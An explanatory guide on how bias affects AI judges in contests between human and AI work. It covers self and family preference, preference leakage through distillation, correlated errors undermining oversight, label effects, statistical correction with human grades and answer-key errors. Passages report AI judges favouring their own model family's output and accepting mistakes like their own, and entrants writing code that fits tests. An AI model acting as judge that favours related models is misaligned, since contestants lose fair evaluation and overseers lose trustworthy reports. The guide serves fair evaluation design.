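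A standard measure of similarity in meaning barely differed between the confident and cautious versions, which both scored at least 0.998 out of 1 against the original papers. An organiser who relied on it to check a rewrite could miss a change that affects the AI judge's scores. A separate measure of factual consistency differed more, at 0.965 for the confident versions and 0.895 for the cautious ones. Counting cautious words before and after a rewrite is an easy extra check. These words can be part of a paper's claims as well as its style, since "may cause" is a weaker claim than "causes".

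### Clues that survived in the physics contest

The physics contest run by Liu and colleagues shows how much evidence of authorship can survive careful blinding. All 32 one-page plans followed the same template, with a title, one sentence each on background and goal, and a method with at most five steps in under 300 words. ChatGPT corrected the grammar in the eight human plans and was told to change as little as possible. The organisers then removed the names and gave every plan the same visual format.

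Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 still correctly identified whether a person or an AI model had written each of the 32 plans. The four human reviewers correctly identified 79% of the AI plans and 72% of the human ones.

The perfect score should be treated with some caution. Each judge saw all the plans together, three by AI and one by a human for each project, so the human plan may have stood out as the odd one out. There were also only eight human plans, and getting all eight right is statistically compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63%.

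Newer models can recognise authorship from a single text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 860 documents, one at a time. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised all the entirely human texts and 96.5% of the entirely AI-written ones. In a separate test, it named the right company for nearly every text by a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. It also named at least one author for 46% of newly posted research papers on language processing. Removing names may therefore not protect a contest from a judge's bias toward models from its own family or toward famous researchers.

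In the physics contest, the AI judges said they recognised AI plans by their uniform five-phase structure, long lists of tools, timelines in round numbers of months and a standard step for managing risks. They said they recognised human plans by specific citations, exact parameter ranges and specialist jargon. These may not be the judges' real reasons, but correcting the plans' grammar would not remove any of these features.

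For each criterion, the table shows the average score for AI plans minus the average for human plans, calculated from the figures that Liu and colleagues report.

| Criterion | Human panel | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
| Choice of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility and risks | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |

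The AI judges' preference was strongest for clarity and resources. The rubric may have contributed. It gives a 5 for resources to a plan that precisely specifies its data, software and computing needs, and also rewards a clear treatment of risks. A judge that applies the rubric literally will reward a long list of tools and a standard paragraph on risks, which a physicist may regard as padding.

Dropping the criteria most closely tied to presentation wouldn't solve the problem. Even on choice of methods, the AI judges favoured the AI plans by 0.84 and 1.01 points more than the human panel did.

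### Whether recognition causes the preference

The AI judges in the physics contest recognised the AI plans and also preferred them. If recognition caused the preference, hiding authorship more thoroughly would remove it. But the study doesn't show that recognition was the cause, and there is some evidence against it.

In an extra run, Liu and colleagues had a judge they call Codex 5.5 Pro score all the plans before they asked it about authorship. It still gave the AI plans an average of 4.51 and the human plans 3.50, so the question about authorship hadn't created the gap. Recognition could still be a cause, because a judge may recognise an author without being asked.

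A weaker judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only 67% of the AI plans. It scored the AI plans 4.24 and the human plans 3.72, a gap about half as large as the other judges'. The smaller gap would fit with recognition of AI authorship contributing to the preference for AI plans. But the gap may also be smaller because Sonnet was worse at noticing features that both reveal AI authorship and earn high marks. Comparing its scores for the 16 AI plans it recognised with its scores for the 8 it took for human would help a little to separate these explanations, although the two groups could differ in quality.

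The human reviewers recognised most of the AI plans but scored them no higher on average. A judge can also apparently have a strong preference for machine-written text without being able to identify it. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly identified whether a person or an AI model had written the prose only 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet in the résumé study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones.

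The experiments with labels are also evidence against recognition as the main cause. When Haverals and Martin told AI judges which passage was AI-written, the judges chose it less often. If the judges in the physics contest had inferred authorship and reacted the same way, the AI plans would have lost marks. A judge that recognised a text as its own would be an exception, since the "own" label raised scores, but the judges in this contest showed no sign of favouring their own developers' models.

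The most likely explanation is that the same features both reveal AI authorship and earn high marks from AI judges. An experiment could test this by adding a standard risk step to half of the human plans and removing it from half of the AI plans. If plans with the risk step scored higher regardless of who the judge thought wrote them, the step itself would be responsible for the difference.

Such an experiment would need more than eight projects. It would also benefit from outside reviewers, because the four human reviewers in the physics contest were co-authors of the study. They graded the plans without seeing names, but they presumably knew what the study was about and could often guess which plans were AI-written. If they marked those plans down for being AI-written, that bias explains part of the difference between the human and AI judges.

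An organiser therefore shouldn't measure whether blinding has worked by how well the judge can guess authorship, because a judge may favour AI entries heavily without being able to identify them, and may score them fairly even if it can.

### Reducing an entry to its claims

Even after the prose is rewritten, the ideas can also reveal whether they came from a person or an AI model. Desai and colleagues asked models separately who had written the prose and who had come up with the ideas. When an AI model had written up or edited a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to a person 99% of the time. When both the ideas and the prose came from an AI model, it correctly attributed the ideas to AI 89% of the time. A current judge might therefore still tell most human entries from AI ones even if a third model rewrote them all.

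These figures probably overstate how well judges would do after a thorough rewrite, because the first group includes human texts that an AI model had only lightly edited. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed about 2% of the words.

A more drastic option is to replace each entry with a list of its claims. Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026) studied something similar with peer reviews in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*. They started with 12,660 human reviews of research papers and had AI models polish them, expand their main criticisms or write reviews from scratch. They then trained a detector to tell whether each sentence's point came from a person, an AI model or both.

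On the original sentences, the detector scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines how many cases it finds with how often it is right. GPT-4o then rewrote the AI-written sentences as short, plain statements without recommendations or evaluative language. The detector's score fell to about 60%, well above the roughly one third expected from guessing among three categories. Part of the remaining accuracy may come from style, because Zou and colleagues left the sentences written by people unchanged.

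The rest probably comes from the substance of the points. People drew on knowledge from outside the paper in 28.0% of their points, compared with 2.7% for AI models. They offered an independent judgement in 28.9% of their points, compared with 11.1% for AI models. Most of the AI models' points were either common to the whole field or already stated in the paper.

An organiser shouldn't try to hide these differences. Outside knowledge and independent judgement are reasons to prefer one review over another, so complete blinding would keep the judge from seeing some of the quality that the contest is meant to measure.

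### Instructions to ignore style

Telling the judge to ignore style takes almost no effort and leaves the entries unchanged, but it can't be relied on to work. *Judging the Judges* tested several strategies for reducing bias on five models, and style was the largest bias it found. Of 20 tests, each of one strategy on one model, five showed a statistically significant benefit, and only two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The best strategy differed between models. Liu and colleagues suggest testing such an instruction as a next step for their contest.

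An organiser can test an instruction on the chosen judge before the contest. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes suitable test cases, which pair a wrong answer, professionally formatted with equations and labelled steps, with a correct answer in plain text. The organiser would run the judge on these pairs with and without the instruction and see whether it chose the correct answer more often with it. The test should also include pairs in which the polished answer is correct. Otherwise, a judge that had started to penalise good formatting would appear to have improved.

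### Choices for a contest organiser

The table sets out the main ways of altering entries before an AI judge sees them.

| Step | What it removes | What may still reveal the author | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing labels | Names, file names, affiliations and other metadata | Style, structure and ideas | References to the author's own earlier work |
| Using one format | Differences in headings, markdown and fonts | Wording, structure and ideas | Layout that helps the reader |
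| Rewriting by a third model | Most habits of wording | Choice and order of points | Expressions of caution, precise claims, the author's own clarity |
| Reducing to a list of claims | Wording, layout and most of the structure | The ideas themselves | Arguments, explanations and practical detail |

Every contest should remove labels, for example by replacing names with random codes, and should give the judge every entry in the same format and by the same method. These steps take little effort and rarely hide anything that matters. In a small side test in *Same Text, Different Filename*, the effect of a label changed when the judge received the text as an uploaded file instead of in the prompt.

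Rewriting the entries makes sense if the contest compares the research ideas of people and AI models, because the writing is then a distraction. If the contest is about who writes better papers, the writing is part of the work, and rewriting it would change what is being compared. Reducing entries to a list of claims is suitable only for comparing ideas or findings. For a project plan, it could remove the detail that shows whether the plan would work.

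The model that does the rewriting should come from a different family than the judge and the contestants. It should rewrite every entry, human and AI, with the same prompt, because rewriting only the human entries would add a difference between the two sides. The human authors should check that the rewriting has not changed their meaning.

It's also worth having both the judge and a human panel score the entries before and after rewriting. Let J be the judge's average score for the AI entries minus its average for the human ones, and let H be the same difference for the panel. The part of the judge's bias that rewriting removes is

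(J before − H before) − (J after − H after)

Suppose J falls from 0.9 to 0.4 and H stays at zero. Rewriting has then removed 0.5 points of bias and left 0.4. If H also falls by 0.5, the bias removed is zero, because rewriting took away an advantage that the human panel valued as much as the AI judge did.

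## Using judges from other model families

An organiser can choose the judges more carefully instead of changing the entries. The strict version uses only judges from other model families, so if Claude competes against a person, GPT and Gemini models may judge but Claude models may not. The looser version uses a mixed panel, which can include models from a contestant's own family as long as no family dominates.

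Cross-family judging is meant to make own-model preference (S) and family preference (F) zero in the score equation. A mixed panel, which includes a judge from the AI contestant's family, only reduces them. When a GPT model competes against a Claude model, these preferences may cancel if the panel has one judge from each family and both judges favour their own family equally. They don't cancel when an AI model competes against a human, because no judge on the panel has a matching preference for the human.

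### Evidence for family preference

Awuni and colleagues used four families of open models as both contestants and judges, and no judge saw its own answers. Each family's judge compared every pair of families on 194 prompts.

Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' support for the same model family. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would again confuse favouritism with strength, since the judge's own family may produce better work. The last column of the table, calculated from the published shares, shows this second comparison. Throughout the table, a pair counts as half a win if the judge changed its verdict when the order changed.

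| Contestant | Share from its own family's judge | Average share from the other judges | Family preference, in points | Result of the obvious test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | −0.4 |

On the obvious test, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair, yet both favour their own family by 7.6 points.

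A judge's preference for a related model's answers could still reflect merit that other judges miss. Awuni and colleagues tested this by adding human verdicts to their statistical model for 248 pairs on which two annotators had agreed, and the family effect barely changed. Judges also assigned about twice as much probability to each token of a related model's answer as to each token of an unrelated model's. Accounting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, which fits the earlier evidence that judges favour predictable wording but doesn't prove that predictability is the cause.

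Newer models show the same pattern. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. All eight models then ranked the eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Judges also ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did.

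Ansari and colleagues don't separate own-model from family preference, because the second figure includes each model's ranking of itself. But the two averages together imply a rough split. Let a be the number of places by which a model raises its own answer, and b the number by which it raises its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. One of the seven other judges in the first comparison is the sibling, so

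a − b/7 = 1.22 and (a + b)/2 = 1.27

This gives a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ 1.2, so replacing a judge with its sibling would remove only about a sixth of the lean.

Both studies probably overstate how far a related judge departs from a neutral one. The outside judges may have favoured their own families' models, which would push the other contestants down. If all four families favour their own equally, the gap between a related judge and a neutral one is three quarters of the measured gap, or about 5 points on average for Awuni and colleagues and 0.95 places for Ansari and colleagues. Physicians had not finished reviewing the medical answers, so it is unclear whether the related or the outside judges ranked those answers better.

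Family preference can appear even when the answers contain almost no prose. In *Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), five models each filled the gaps in 3,800 German medical exam questions with a word or short term, and nine AI judges marked the answers right or wrong. In five of six comparisons, a judge marked answers from another model in its own family right more often than judges from other families did. The difference was 6.6 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini judging GPT-5 Nano, and ranged from 4.0 points to 11.5 for Gemma 3 4B judging Gemma 3 27B. In the sixth comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers right less often than judges from other families did, by 6.2 points.

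Philipp and colleagues used ten physicians' marks to measure the judges' accuracy, but measured bias against the other AI judges. The bias calculation does not remove a judge's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B agreed least with the physicians and may have passed too many answers from every model. Subtracting its excess leniency toward unrelated models would show how much of the 11.5 points is family preference.

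Not every study finds that judges favor related models. The physics contest showed no same-vendor preference. In the Laurito data, Żatuchin estimates that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose each other's texts 2.2 points less often than expected, although one pair of related models is weak evidence about families in general.

### Models trained on a judge's output

Models from different developers can still be related. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs, which can pass on the other model's habits of style and content. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained this way.

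GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, on each set of answers. They then had the three teachers judge pairwise comparisons between these "students". For each student in a pair, the preference leakage score uses

(share from its own teacher − average share from both teachers) / average share from both teachers

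and averages the result over the two students. Suppose two students are equally good, and each teacher picks its own student 62% of the time and the other 38%. The average share is 50%, so the score is 12/50, or 24%. This is close to the 23.6% that Li, Sun and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Gemini. They then varied how the judge was related to the model that had supplied the training data.

| Source of the student's training data | Leakage score |
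|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| An earlier student of the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model in the judge's series | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same developer | 2.8% |

The second row matters most for distillation because the preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training. The results also show that models from different developers can have similar preferences. For students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1% with Mistral 7B as the student and 1.7% with a larger student model, so each teacher favoured the other's student about as much as its own.

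The teachers disagreed, but we can't tell from these scores which of them was wrong. Human verdicts on pairs of answers provide some separate evidence. In these pairs, one answer was by a model such as Vicuna, which Li, Sun and colleagues treat as a student of GPT-4. GPT-4's rate of errors in favour of such models was 17.8 percentage points higher than its rate of errors against them.

Distillation makes it hard to certify that a judge comes from a different family than the contestants. Vicuna, for example, is a Llama model trained on ChatGPT conversations, so it has ties to both Meta and OpenAI. Most developers don't disclose their training data, and even a small share of a judge's output in that data may matter. Leakage rose with the proportion of such data, and there was no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Asking the judge whether it recognises a contestant's answers doesn't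 help either, since models recognised the answers of models trained on their output at about the rate of random guessing. An organiser can ask AI entrants to name their base model and any models whose outputs they trained on, but should describe a judge as having no known relation to the contestants rather than as independent.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes can also favour a contestant, whether or not it has any known relation to the judge. For Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the first step was to measure how similar two models' errors are. Simple agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree often just by both being right. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

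similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ answer multiple-choice questions with n options, chance agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1)

For two models that are each right 70% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52. The first term covers questions that both get right, and the second covers questions where both pick the same wrong option. If the models actually agree 76% of the time, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more often than their accuracy predicts, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so it captures differences in confidence.

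Goel and colleagues measured how closely the errors of nine judges resembled those of 39 models. The models also answered 8,707 questions in free text, and the judges marked the answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since better models deserve higher marks and also resemble strong judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

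A judge from the same family as one of the models being compared can reverse their ranking. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama got 51% correct and Qwen2.5 7B got 41%.

As with judges' own wrong answers, the likely reason is that a judge accepts mistakes it would make itself, though the study is correlational and doesn't prove this. If this explanation is right, a judge could treat people unfairly even without responding to style, because it would more readily accept mistakes that resemble its own. Goel and colleagues tested only AI contestants, so their study doesn't show whether people's mistakes resemble an AI judge's less than other models' mistakes do.

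Choosing judges from different developers may also help less as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that the more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes were.

### A contest with known biases

To see how much bias a cross-family panel can correct, suppose the human and AI entries in a contest are equally good, so a fair judge would give the AI side a win share of 50%. Every AI judge has a preference for machine text that adds 20 percentage points to that share. When the model that wrote the AI entries is the judge, its preference for its own text adds another 6 points. No judge has any other preference based on model family.

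| Judge | Calculation | AI win share |
|---|---|---|
| The contestant's own model | 50 + 20 + 6 | 76% |
| Panel of three, including that model | 50 + 20 + 6/3 | 72% |
| Cross-family judges | 50 + 20 | 70% |
| Fair judge | 50 | 50% |

The panel figure is the average share of votes. Replacing the contestant's own model with judges from other model families removes 6 of the 26 points of bias. Adding more AI judges does not change the remaining 20 points.

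Counting majority verdicts can make the bias worse. Suppose each of three cross-family judges picks the AI entry with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The AI entry wins at least two of the three votes with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If three judges each prefer the AI side in 70% of comparisons and vote independently, the AI side wins 78% of the majority verdicts, but it wins only 70% if the judges always vote alike. An organiser who uses majority verdicts should therefore also publish how often each judge prefers the AI side.

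Using judges from other model families works much better for comparing two AI models than for comparing AI with human work. Between two AI models, the judges' shared preference for machine text cancels out if it benefits both equally. If the texts are equally good, the judge's own model would win 56% of comparisons when judging itself, 52% with the mixed panel and 50% with cross-family judges. In comparisons with human work, the shared preference remains even with a cross-family panel.

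### Putting judges on one scale

Averaging raw scores gives more influence to judges whose scores vary more. Suppose judge A's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, while judge B's average 7 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gives a human entry 6 and an AI entry 9. B gives the human entry 8 and the AI entry 7. The raw averages are 7 for the human entry and 8 for the AI entry, so the AI entry wins.

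Standardising puts both judges on the same scale:

standardised score = (score − judge's average) / judge's standard deviation

The human entry now gets 0.5 from A and 2 from B, for an average of 1.25. The AI entry gets 2 and 0, for an average of 1, so the human entry wins. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical tests for AI models, standardises each rater's scores in this way when it compares clinicians with a panel of AI judges.

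Differences in severity between judges, like those at Agents4Science, become a problem if each judge skips the entries from its own model family. An organiser can then standardise each judge's scores, using the judge's average and standard deviation on a set of entries that all the judges have scored. The calculation should pool human and AI entries, because standardising each group separately would erase the difference between them. Standardising can also magnify noise if a judge gives almost everything the same score.

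Raw points can also hide favouritism. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of 5 lower than the other judges did. Yet it ranked those answers 2.2 places higher than they did, because it marked everyone else's answers down even more. Rankings avoid differences in how judges use the scale, but they don't show how large the gaps between answers are.

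### How much each extra judge adds

Extra judges reduce random error most when their errors are independent. If k judges' votes each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

By the same correction that applied to repeated choices by one human rater, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/ρ.

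Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine judges from seven families. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes

Even an unlimited number of such judges would count as only about 2.6 votes. On a separate set of pairwise comparisons, the nine judges counted as 2.0 votes.

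Choosing judges from different families barely helped. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. When Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each family, the seven remaining judges were worth 1.9 independent votes. These results come from classification tasks and somewhat older models, so the exact figures may not apply to research proposals.

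Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Similarly, in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four AI judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians when assessing whether 50 answers expressed enough uncertainty.

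More elaborate ways of combining votes barely improved Kohli's panel. Weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on the sentence task from 72.0% to 72.2%, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The best panel Philipp and colleagues found for their medical questions agreed with physicians almost exactly as well as the best single judge did.

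The ranking of judges changes with the task, so the best judge from one contest may not be the best for another. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time on emergency-room cases, the highest of eight judges. On a set of landmark diagnostic cases, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 agreed with physicians only 28% to 30% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed 68% of the time. An organiser therefore needs human grades on the same kind of work to find the best judge for a contest.

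## Checking AI verdicts against human graders and measurable outcomes

An organiser can use human grades to correct an AI judge's win share, as well as to choose the judge. If people grade a random sample of the contests, their verdicts show how far off the AI judge's win share is. Correcting for this error removes a bias that all AI judges share, which adding more AI judges would not do.

### The correction and its margin of error

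The corrected figure is

corrected win share = judge's share on the large set + (human share on the sample − judge's share on the sample)

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 for cases where an easily obtained prediction stands in for a measurement that is hard to obtain. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) works out how the method performs with AI judges.

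Suppose an AI judge compares human and AI work in 1,000 contests and picks the AI work in 62% of them. In 200 other contests from the same pool, a person also picks a winner. The judge picks the AI work in 61% of these and people pick it in 48%, a gap of 13 points. Subtracting that gap from 62% gives a corrected win share of 49%, so the AI work no longer leads.

The 200 shared contests might break down like this:

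| | People chose the AI work | People chose the human work |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose the AI work | 78 | 44 |
| Judge chose the human work | 18 | 60 |

The judge and the people disagree on 62 contests, or 31%. Many of those disagreements cancel out in the correction, which depends only on the difference between 44 and 18. But they all add noise. The variance of the corrected share is

p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m

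where p is the judge's share on the large set of n contests, m is the size of the shared sample, d is the rate of disagreement and g is the gap between the judge's share and the human share. In the example this is

0.62 × 0.38/1,000 + (0.31 − 0.13²)/200 = 0.0017

The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of that, or about 8 percentage points. The 200 human verdicts alone give 48%, plus or minus 7 points, so adding the 1,000 AI verdicts makes the estimate slightly less precise. With the other figures unchanged, disagreement would have to be below about 22% for the simple correction to be more precise than the human verdicts alone.

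A weighted version avoids this loss:

weighted share = human share on the sample + λ × (judge's share on the large set − judge's share on the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best value depends on how closely those verdicts track the human ones. Here it is about 0.34, which gives an estimate of 48%, plus or minus 6.4 points.

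The gain is still small. If r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the variance formula that Chen, Lu and colleagues give implies that the combined data are worth

m / (1 − r² × n/(n + m))

human verdicts. In the example r² is 0.16, so the total comes to about 230, and the 1,000 AI verdicts have added the equivalent of 30 human ones. With an r² of 0.4 they would add 100. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, offers a rule of thumb based on simulations: a judge is worth using if r² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. By that rule, the organiser in the example should drop the AI judge and pay for more human grading.

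The uncorrected figure, 62% plus or minus 3 points, looks the most precise because its margin doesn't include the judge's bias. Arawjo warns researchers never to run statistical tests on raw AI scores, even after showing that the judge agrees well with people. In the simulations, the risk of a false finding from numerical scores was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a small, consistent bias barely lowers agreement, but looks statistically significant when the judge makes few random errors.

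Chen, Lu and colleagues tested the corrections on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged contests between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, and a random tenth of the human votes served as the graded sample. Over 1,000 random splits, some of the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win share. The weighted intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for the simple correction. The correction removed the bias, but these judges seem to have added little or no information, because the human votes in each graded sample, only 41 to 49 of them, would alone give an interval of about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula.

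### Choosing the graded sample

The simple correction assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the graded sample as in the large set. Drawing the sample at random from the same contests makes this likely, but picking the contests with the widest score gaps or reusing grades from last year's contest does not.

The example shows how badly a correction based on reused grades can fail. The judge chose the AI work in 81% of the contests where people preferred it (78 of 96) and in 42% of those where they preferred the human work (44 of 104). Suppose those two rates stay the same in a new set of contests. If people would prefer the AI work in only 30% of them, the judge would choose it in 54%, an error of 24 points. If people would prefer it in 70%, the judge would also choose it in 70%. Subtracting the old error of 13 points would give the wrong result in both cases.

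Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that uses the two rates directly:

corrected share = (0.62 − 0.42) / (0.81 − 0.42) = 0.51

This method stays valid when the share of deserved AI wins changes, as long as the two rates stay the same. It is less precise, though, because dividing by 0.39 magnifies every error in the estimates. The margin of error grows to about 18 points. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested was accurate enough for this method to beat human grading alone.

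| Method in the example | AI win share | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, uncorrected | 62% | 3 |
| 200 human verdicts alone | 48% | 7 |
| Simple correction | 49% | 8 |
| Weighted correction | 48% | 6 |
| Correction from the two rates | 51% | 18 |

The rates may also differ between contestants. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), AI judges marked two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, passed Qwen 2.5's right answers 38 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, but for Gemma 3 the difference was only 9 points. Using a single graded sample to correct both models' scores could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

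An organiser with several AI entrants therefore needs a graded sample from each. In the product test by Laurito and colleagues, a correction based on GPT-4's descriptions would have been off by 16 points if applied to GPT-3.5's.

The margins in the table are also calculated as if the 200 human verdicts were independent, so they are too narrow if only a few people gave all the verdicts. Arawjo's software does not calculate any correction from fewer than 15 human grades, and it is better to collect more than that minimum.

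### Disagreement among human graders

Even a perfect correction only recovers the grades people would have given. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) presents another way to correct AI judges with human grades, and notes that the corrected judge inherits the limitations of those grades.

Human graders are an imperfect check on AI verdicts because they disagree with each other. In the student-proposal study by Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, a single reviewer ordered two proposals the same way as the whole panel 83% of the time and picked the panel's favourite for 70% of the research questions. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 80.5% and 55%. The human figures are probably too high, since each reviewer's own ranking appears to count towards the panel's average.

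Random disagreement pulls a win share towards one half. Suppose the AI work is truly better in 70% of contests, and each grader picks the better entry 68% of the time, the rate implied by experts' agreement on research ideas. People would then give the AI side

0.7 × 0.68 + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.57

Grading more contests would make the 57% estimate more precise but wouldn't move it closer to 70%. Having three people grade each contest and taking the majority would raise the estimate to 60%, if their errors are independent. So an organiser who only needs to know which side is ahead can use one grader per contest and grade more contests, but measuring the size of the lead takes several graders per contest.

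The student proposals also show why overall agreement with people is a poor test of fairness. GPT-4.1's scores differed from the panel's average by 0.48 points on average, compared with 0.57 for a typical reviewer, yet it favoured the AI-assisted proposals and the panel did not. An organiser should therefore compare the judge with the panel separately for human and AI entries.

### Labels and suspicions of authorship

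Labels also sway people. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024), online workers compared human text with text by GPT-4o, Claude 2 or Llama 3.1 8B. The texts were reworded encyclopaedia introductions, news summaries and persuasive paragraphs. Some workers saw no labels, some saw the correct labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated", and some saw those labels swapped. Each condition had 600 pairs per type of text, and three workers judged each pair. The table shows how often they preferred the text a person had actually written.

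| Type of text | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% |
| Summaries | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% |
| Persuasion | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% |

Without labels, the workers slightly preferred the AI text. Correct labels raised the share who chose the human text by about 15 percentage points, which reversed the result for every type of text. Swapping the labels moved that share by 32 to 37 points. This is more than twice the shift that Haverals and Martin found among people, so the size of the effect depends on the task or the graders.

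Hiding the labels was enough to prevent prejudice against AI work in the study by Zhu and colleagues because the workers mostly couldn't tell AI text from human text. When they guessed, they were wrong about half the time for rewording and persuasion and 43% of the time for summaries. Expert graders may be better at recognizing AI work, as the physicists in the contest run by Liu and colleagues were, so prejudice could affect their grades even without labels.

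If human graders are prejudiced against AI work, the correction formula carries that prejudice into the final result. Suppose a fair panel would give the AI side 55%, but graders who suspect AI authorship bring this down to 48%. The correction will move the judge's figure towards 48%. The earlier test for this bias looks at how graders scored human work that they mistook for AI work, so they have to guess the author of each entry. They should guess only after all the scores are in.

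### Errors in the answer key

Even tasks with a single right answer may not avoid these problems, because people usually write the answer key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from physicists, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It asks for numerical answers, which a program can mark, because using an AI model to compare formulas would have introduced another source of error.

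GPT-6 Astra, with web access, got 49 of the 50 right. It first appeared to have missed several more, but when Chandra and colleagues checked those problems with the experts who wrote them, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every such case, Astra's answer matched the corrected one.

An uncorrected key would therefore have understated the AI's ability, and only the AI's apparent mistakes prompted anyone to recheck it. In a contest between people and AI models, an organiser should recheck the key whenever a strong entrant on either side disagrees with it, because rechecking only the AI's lost points would favour the AI. Unclear questions also complicate grading. Two of the problems left a convention unspecified, so Chandra and colleagues had to accept more than one answer.

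### Proof checkers, test suites and forecasts

For some work, an organiser can replace the judge's opinion with a result that doesn't depend on style or authorship.

A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument written in a formal language. OpenAI released a formal proof with its September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the open problems that Chandra and colleagues list as solved by AI. A checker applies the same rules to human and AI proofs. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and a checker can't assess whether a theorem is important or a proof is readable. An AI model may also formalise a proof much faster than a person, so a contest that doesn't allow for this will partly measure skill in writing formal code.

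A test suite does the same job for software by running each program on a set of inputs and checking the outputs. A program can pass every test and still fail on a case that the tests don't cover. Keeping some tests secret until the contest closes makes it harder for an entrant to write code that fits the tests without solving the problem. Running time or memory use can separate programs that pass every test, but whether the code is easy to maintain remains a matter of judgement.

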